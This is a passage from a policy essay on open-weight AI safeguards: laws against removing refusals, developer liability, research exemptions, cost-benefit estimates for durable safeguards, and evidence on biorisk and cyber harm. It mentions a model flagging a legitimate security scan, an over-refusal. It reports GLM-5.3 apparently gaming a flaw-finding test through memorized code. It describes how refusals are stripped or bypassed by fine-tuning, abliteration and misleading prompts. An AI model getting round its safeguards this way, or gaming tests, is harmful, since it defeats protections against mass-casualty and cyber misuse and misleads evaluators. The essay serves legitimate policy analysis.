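| British bill of 2025 | Models made or adapted for child abuse images | Only if adapted for that purpose |
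| Llama 3.2 use policy | Intentional removal of safety measures | Yes, but only Meta can enforce it |
| Hugging Face's policy | Models designed for hacking and other prohibited uses | Not by itself |

### What developers would owe

A rule against removal might lead developers to neglect their own safeguards, on the grounds that anyone who defeats them is a criminal. Courts don't always accept that excuse, because negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, which in some cases includes harm from other people's crimes. An uncensored GLM-5.3 was on sale within about three days, so the developer of a similar model could hardly claim that removal was unforeseeable.

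It is less clear what reasonable care would require. *Guardrails Under Test* proposes that developers test how well a model resists the removal of refusals before they release it openly. *Beyond the Binary* holds that developers who choose open release are responsible for investing in safeguards that survive modification. At a minimum, a developer could measure how often harmless fine-tuning removes the safeguard and warn users about the result. This measurement would take little effort and would show whether the safeguard could work as a legal line.

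A strict duty could amount to a ban on open models, since nobody can make a safeguard permanent. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while wanting to prohibit everything that makes such models good. One compromise could be a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they meet set conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes one for open weights. A safe harbour could require companies to publish a removal test without requiring a particular score.

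People who modify models may also become liable for harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, companies that deploy modified models are responsible for them. EU countries must apply the directive from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it counts as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it could apply to a company selling an uncensored model but probably not to a hobbyist who gives one away. A victim would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which could be hard if the model worked as advertised.

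### What a line could achieve

At present, someone can publish an uncensored model and say, accurately in most places, that this is allowed and that other people's crimes are not their concern. A clear law against publishing such models would remove that excuse. A company that continued would know the risk it was taking, and a victim would have a simpler case against it.

The rule could also make copies harder to find. Three accounts made more than half of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs survey, so a few enforcement actions might affect a large share of the supply. Platforms would have a firmer reason to act, and could apply one test to every model instead of guessing what each uploader intended. A platform can't easily base a consistent policy on general unease like that of George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, who told Stokel-Walker that uncensored models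 were "certainly problematic."

Social norms might also change. Publishing an uncensored model is now a respectable hobby, with public rankings and download counts. The British adverts warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal coincided with a temporary pause in the growth of those attacks. People who modify models mainly for recognition might respond similarly.

### Research, wrongly refused requests and speech

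Safety researchers need to remove safeguards. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Anthropic did so to find out what open-weight models could do if misused, and outside testers found published defences weaker than their developers had claimed. A broad ban on removing safeguards would make this work legally risky for researchers without a legal department.

Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal activity largely determines whether it refuses, and that removing this part makes the model much more willing to answer. Their discovery helped explain why refusals are so fragile, and it also became the basis of the most popular method for removing them. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether Hugging Face should allow the resulting models.

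Copyright law shows that exemptions for research need careful drafting. Section 1201 has exemptions for encryption research and security testing, and the Librarian of Congress can add others every three years. In 2024, researchers who study bias and other faults in generative AI asked for one. The Copyright Office advised against it, largely because companies were hindering the research through their terms of service and account suspensions, which section 1201 doesn't govern. A rule that banned only publishing weights with the safeguards removed would cause fewer problems for researchers, because they could still remove safeguards in private and share the weights with others who have agreed to keep them secure.

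Many people have legitimate requests that models refuse. Hugging Face's staff ran into this when they investigated the attack on their systems. In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company's co-founder makes the same argument for its service, saying that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". Yet the company had no robust way to check its customers' identities, so it couldn't tell whether they were defenders. Police might also use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks, according to Michigan Public. Licensed services that verify their customers could meet these needs without making the weights available to everyone.

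Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the removal tool Heretic, has a deeper objection. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, creating a stifling intellectual climate. He sees models as tools, which some people will inevitably misuse. His complaint is strongest when a safeguard has nothing to do with safety. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. A law protecting every refusal a developer built in would have made that a crime and given Chinese censorship legal force in other countries.

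A legislature can answer this by listing the harms in the law. The rule might protect safeguards against help with mass-casualty weapons, serious computer crime and child abuse imagery, and leave people free to remove all others. Weidmann's objection is weaker against this rule, since elected lawmakers would choose which safeguards to protect. But the common removal methods don't distinguish between kinds of refusal. A hobbyist who wanted a model that writes fiction more frankly would have to keep the protected refusals or restore them afterwards, which takes more skill than running a single command.

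American courts would also have to consider freedom of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. In the DVD case, the appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech, but upheld the order against DeCSS because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. A lawyer could defend a ban on publishing uncensored weights in the same way. It would be harder to defend a ban on a research paper explaining how removal works, so a rule should exempt such papers.

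### Publishers abroad and enforcement

DeCSS also shows the limits of such a rule. In 2003, Norwegian courts acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, who had helped write the program as a teenager, and DeCSS remained easy to find. Uncensored weights could spread in the same way. The most capable open-weight models come from China, the people who modify them live in many countries, and anyone can download the modified models from countries where publishing them is legal.

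Pressure on companies can still have an effect. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models depicting real people after payment processors pressed it to. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users then organised to save what they could and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find on Civitai but did not remove them from the internet. It might have achieved more if both platforms had enforced the same rule.

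A rule also has to be enforced. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found models on Hugging Face that plainly violated the platform's existing policy. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the EU's ban took effect. One day is too short to judge the ban, but to enforce it, regulators will have to find the operators, many of whom may be outside the EU, or persuade others to block the sites.

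Enforcement is most practical against companies that sell uncensored models and accounts that distribute them in bulk. They are few, they operate in public, and many depend on payment services or platforms that want to stay within the law. A rule limited to these companies and accounts, and to a short list of serious harms, would not affect most researchers and hobbyists. But it would not stop a skilled group from removing a safeguard in private, so a developer worried about biological weapons would still need a safeguard that is hard to defeat.

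## Weighing levels of durability against what they cost

A durable safeguard costs money to build and can make a model worse at legitimate work. Before building one, a developer should estimate how much harm it would prevent, which depends on how hard the safeguard is to remove and what attackers could use instead.

### What each level of durability achieves

The table below assumes a popular model. Each of the first four levels also stops the people in the rows above it. The fourth level assumes that the strongest person or company likely to share an uncensored copy has $50,000 to spend, and that the cost of removal falls by a factor of between 1.4 and 4.2 each year, the two rates used earlier.

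| What removal takes | Whom the safeguard stops | For how long | If uncensored copies exist | If unprotected rivals exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, often by accident | Casual users of the original model | Until they use an adapted version | Stops only people who don't look for a copy | Stops only people who don't switch or whom the rivals can't help |
| Tens of dollars, on purpose | Casual users of adapted versions | Days | As above | As above |
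| Hundreds to a few thousand dollars | Most people acting alone | Days to weeks | As above | As above |
| Tens of thousands to $1 million | Most hobbyists, small companies and criminal groups | 6 months to 2 years at $100,000; 2 to 9 years at $1 million | As above, so the extra durability is wasted | As above |
| About as much as the best alternative, or more | Only people who can't afford the alternative, but the release adds little or no risk | Until they can afford removal or the alternative | The release adds risk if its copies are cheaper than the alternative | Easy to reach, because the alternative is cheap, but prevents little harm |

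The last level is not a fixed sum of money, because it depends on what the alternative costs.

Refusals belong near the top of the table. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment that undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The experiment used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the essay argues that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying weakness. But a company that hosts a model can monitor its fine-tuning service or close it.

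Many attackers could defeat GLM-5.3's refusals for almost nothing, even though the cost of removing them, a few thousand dollars at most, suggests the third level. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's tests a misleading prompt got past the refusals 64% of the time, and another technique that left the weights unchanged did so 92% of the time. The tests measured only whether the model would cooperate, because the simulation didn't run any code. Fasano and colleagues report that the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

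Even the cheapest safeguards will stop some people. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a safeguard, and AI agents can supply the skill but not the incentive.

Nobody has demonstrated a safeguard at the fourth level. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said that current techniques withstand a few dozen fine-tuning steps, or "maybe a couple hundred at best", and that selecting the training data improves resistance about tenfold. Tse and colleagues say tamper-resistance research aims to make removing a safeguard nearly as much work as retraining the whole model. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models don't mention any tampering tests, so outsiders often can't tell how close a particular model comes to that goal.

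### What a safeguard costs

Filtering the training data requires computing power, staff and testing. If these added 1% to a $200 million project, they would cost $2 million, though the developer could reuse the filter for later models. A mistake is the larger financial risk, because a developer who discovers after pretraining that the filter missed something important has to repeat the pretraining, rely on a weaker safeguard or keep the weights private.

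Defences added after pretraining avoid that risk but have often damaged the model. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR preserved harmless abilities, but later tests showed severe damage. Filtering did much less damage, though a filtered model is less useful to biologists, who may need the missing knowledge for vaccines.

A developer can put a rough price on lost ability. Suppose 100,000 people use a model and each would gain $200 a year from it. If a safeguard makes the model 5% less valuable to them, it costs them $1 million a year in total. TAR's loss was far greater than 5%, so on a widely used model it could easily cost users more than the harm it prevented.

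Refusals also obstruct legitimate users directly. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a team that asked Claude Fable 5 to scan a program called OpenWorker for security flaws, and the model's safeguards flagged the request. Users of today's open-weight models can remove a mistaken refusal cheaply. If removal cost $100,000, most of them would have to accept it. A developer should therefore make a refusal durable only if it is confident that few people have a good reason to get around that refusal.

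Durable safeguards would also make safety research more expensive. If ten teams each had to spend $20,000 to remove a safeguard, they would spend $200,000 in total, and teams at small universities might not try. The developer could spare researchers most of this cost by giving vetted ones a version without the safeguard, though somebody might leak it.

The most serious drawback is false assurance, in which a developer releases a dangerous model because it overestimates the safeguard. A developer relying on published results could easily make this mistake. TAR's creators had to lower their claim about its durability, and the strongest result for filtering is in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* explains why filtering alone does not prove durability. Leaving a harmful dataset out of training ensures that the weights contain no information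 about that dataset. But the model may have learned related knowledge that transfers to the harmful task, or its weights may be arranged so that a little fine-tuning teaches it the task.

### Estimating the benefit

A simple estimate subtracts the costs of a safeguard from the harm it prevents:

net benefit = N × s × p × H − K

N is the number of attempts to cause harm with the model, s is the share of attempts the safeguard stops, p is the chance that an attempt would have succeeded, H is the average harm from a success, and K is the total cost of the safeguard. If the safeguard stops 60% of people but holds for only three months of a year, s is 15% for that year.

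This formula assumes that everybody the safeguard stops gives up. If only a share g gives up, and the rest switch to an alternative that offers a chance of success p₀, each person stopped reduces the expected number of successes by less than p. The developer should then replace p with:

p − (1 − g) × p₀

The result can be negative, as it was for Cedar in the earlier example, whose safeguard pushed people towards a better model.

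A hypothetical model that is good at hacking could be released when it is the strongest open-weight model or when it is only the fifth strongest. The model and the safeguard are the same in both cases. All the figures are invented.

| | Strongest open model | Fifth strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the first year (N) | 1,000 | 300 |
| Share stopped (s) | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of success with this model (p) | 10% | 10% |
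| Chance of success with the best unprotected alternative (p₀) | 4% | 12% |
| Share of stopped people who give up (g) | 20% | 20% |
| Harm per success (H) | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of the safeguard (K) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Successes prevented | 10.2 | 0.18 |
| Harm prevented | $5.1 million | $90,000 |
| Net benefit | $4.1 million | −$910,000 |

The columns differ in two inputs, but only the alternative's chance of success (p₀) determines whether the safeguard is worth its cost. If the strongest model attracted only 300 attempts, the safeguard would still have a net benefit of $530,000. If the model attracted 1,000 attempts but the alternative offered a 12% chance of success, the safeguard would have a net cost of $700,000.

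Making the safeguard on the fifth-strongest model more durable would not make it worth its cost. Even if it stopped all 300 attempts, it would prevent only $600,000 of harm. Getting more of the people it stops to give up would help more. If half of them gave up instead of a fifth, the safeguard would prevent $900,000 of harm at its original durability, which would almost cover its cost.

Durability is much more valuable for the strongest model. If the safeguard held all year and stopped 60% of attempts, it would prevent $20.4 million of harm. But if a better model without safeguards appeared after four months, the figure would fall to $7.6 million, because most people it stopped after that could switch to the new model.

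A model's rank doesn't show how far ahead it is, so a developer should look at what each rival can do on the harmful task.

A positive net benefit from the safeguard also doesn't justify releasing the model. In the example, 1,000 people would succeed 100 times using the strongest model without a safeguard and 40 times using only the alternative, so releasing the model without a safeguard adds 60 successes, or $30 million of harm. The safeguard reduces that to $24.9 million. It is worth adding if the developer is going to release the model anyway. But if the developer publishes the weights only because of the safeguard, the release adds $24.9 million of harm, which its benefits would have to outweigh.

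The estimate leaves out some harms and benefits of releasing a model. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, so its release may lead to harm through those models too. Defenders can use the open-weight model to repair their systems, and a safeguard that blocks this work reduces that benefit.

### What experts expect in biology

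Biology needs different figures because a single success could kill a great many people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

| Situation | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
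|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, the protective measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 89%. That figure does not apply to safeguards on open-weight models, because the forecasters were asked to imagine that the most advanced models had to have closed weights and safeguards against trick prompts, and that DNA suppliers in the major economies had to screen customers and orders.

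It does show how large the harm could be. An extra 0.95 percentage points of annual risk of an event that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 950 more expected deaths a year. A safeguard that prevented just 1% of that increase would save about 9.5 lives a year on average. At an illustrative $10 million per life, that is worth about $95 million a year, many times the likely cost of a filter. For the strongest model in biology, even a safeguard that stops very few people could be worthwhile.

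The comparison with rivals still matters, however, since the 1% might shrink to almost nothing if equally capable models had no safeguard.

The forecasts are uncertain. Most experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. A high test score also doesn't mean the rest of the forecast will come true. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to novices' success, and a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute found that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028 after seeing the result. Generalist forecasters had predicted that result more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. A developer should try the calculation with a much smaller increase in risk. If the increase were a tenth as large, a safeguard that prevented 1% of it would still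 be worth about $9.5 million a year.

### Turning effort into risk

The hardest input to estimate is the share of attempts that a safeguard stops (s). The safety case by Clymer and colleagues offers a way to derive a safeguard's effect from tests. A test team seeks answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each member has obtained after each hour of work. The developer then puts the time spent evading the safeguards into the risk formula given earlier, where it reduces the time would-be attackers have for the attack itself.

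Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They think it is generally better than no model, but warn that overly cautious estimates could raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

An open-weight developer could use the safety case's tests and calculation, but not its whole argument. The argument depends on the safeguards staying in place, and the evidence that they will is that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both willing and able to remove them. For a popular open-weight model, more than a thousand people may be willing to remove the safeguards, and some of them will be able to.

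The argument also depends on the developer's ability to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated somebody finding a way past all of a hosted model's safeguards at once. Because attacks take time to prepare, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit. A company that needs one month to repair its safeguards or restrict access would therefore act in time. An open-weight developer can't do either, so the risk would keep rising until it reached that of a model without safeguards.

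A short-lived safeguard therefore makes little difference in the long run to a harm that doesn't become less likely with time. Suppose an unprotected model would cause 0.2 disasters a year, and a safeguard cuts this by 90% but lasts three months. Over five years, the expected number of disasters falls from 1 to 0.955, a 4.5% reduction. A developer with a strict limit on risk would have to show that the model stays below the limit without its safeguard, or that defences will be ready before the safeguard fails.

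### How much harm open models have caused

Forecasts and safety cases both rely heavily on judgement, so evidence about real attacks is important. In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, published on 6 October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the warnings about open models had been exaggerated. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) repeats the core of the argument, which is that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made Claude Mythos Preview so alarming in April, yet more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Attacks would have increased, but by speeding up what was already happening rather than by a sudden leap.

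Lambert argues that if open models were about to cripple computer systems everywhere, as the warnings predict, some sign of it should have appeared by now. Blanco also cites Lambert's point that public reports link most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. If so, a safeguard on an open model would prevent less harm than its developer might assume.

A quiet month can rule out some predictions but not others. Lambert's essay appeared 39 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. If serious attacks came at random, and investigators always identified the model, the chance of seeing none in that time would be:

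| Average rate of serious attacks | Chance of none in 39 days |
|---|---|
| One a week | 0.4% |
| One a month | 28% |
| One a year | 90% |

The lack of publicly known attacks is therefore strong evidence against weekly attacks, weak evidence against monthly ones and almost none against a yearly disaster. Investigators often can't identify the model used, which weakens the evidence further. The lack of known attacks is also little evidence about smaller crimes. In the example of the strongest open model, an unprotected release led to 100 successful attacks a year at $500,000 each. About eight such attacks a month might never attract public attention.

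Later events made Lambert less confident. By 30 October, security researchers and companies had disclosed so many critical flaws, including one affecting GitLab, that people were calling the month "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a damaging period of adjustment. The disclosures don't show that open models caused the trouble, and in some cases defenders may have found the flaw before attackers did. Lambert takes the heavy workload of emergency response teams as a sign that the system is working.

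Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have needed to get victims to visit it. A model's score at writing exploits can therefore overstate the chance that a real attack succeeds (p).

Tests of how well a model finds flaws can also mislead. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it memorized in training. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what somebody has changed, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Anthropic's tests showed that GLM-5.3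 can find unknown flaws too, but a developer still shouldn't use a test score directly as p.

Lower estimates of harm could reverse the decision even for the strongest model. In the worked example, the safeguard cost $1 million and prevented 10.2 successful attacks, so it is worth the money only if the average successful attack causes more than about $98,000 of damage. At $50,000 per attack, the safeguard would cost about $490,000 more than the damage it prevented. A developer who shares Lambert's view of hacking could reasonably spend little on durable refusals of hacking requests and still pay for a filter in biology, where one successful attack could cause more harm than thousands of ordinary break-ins.
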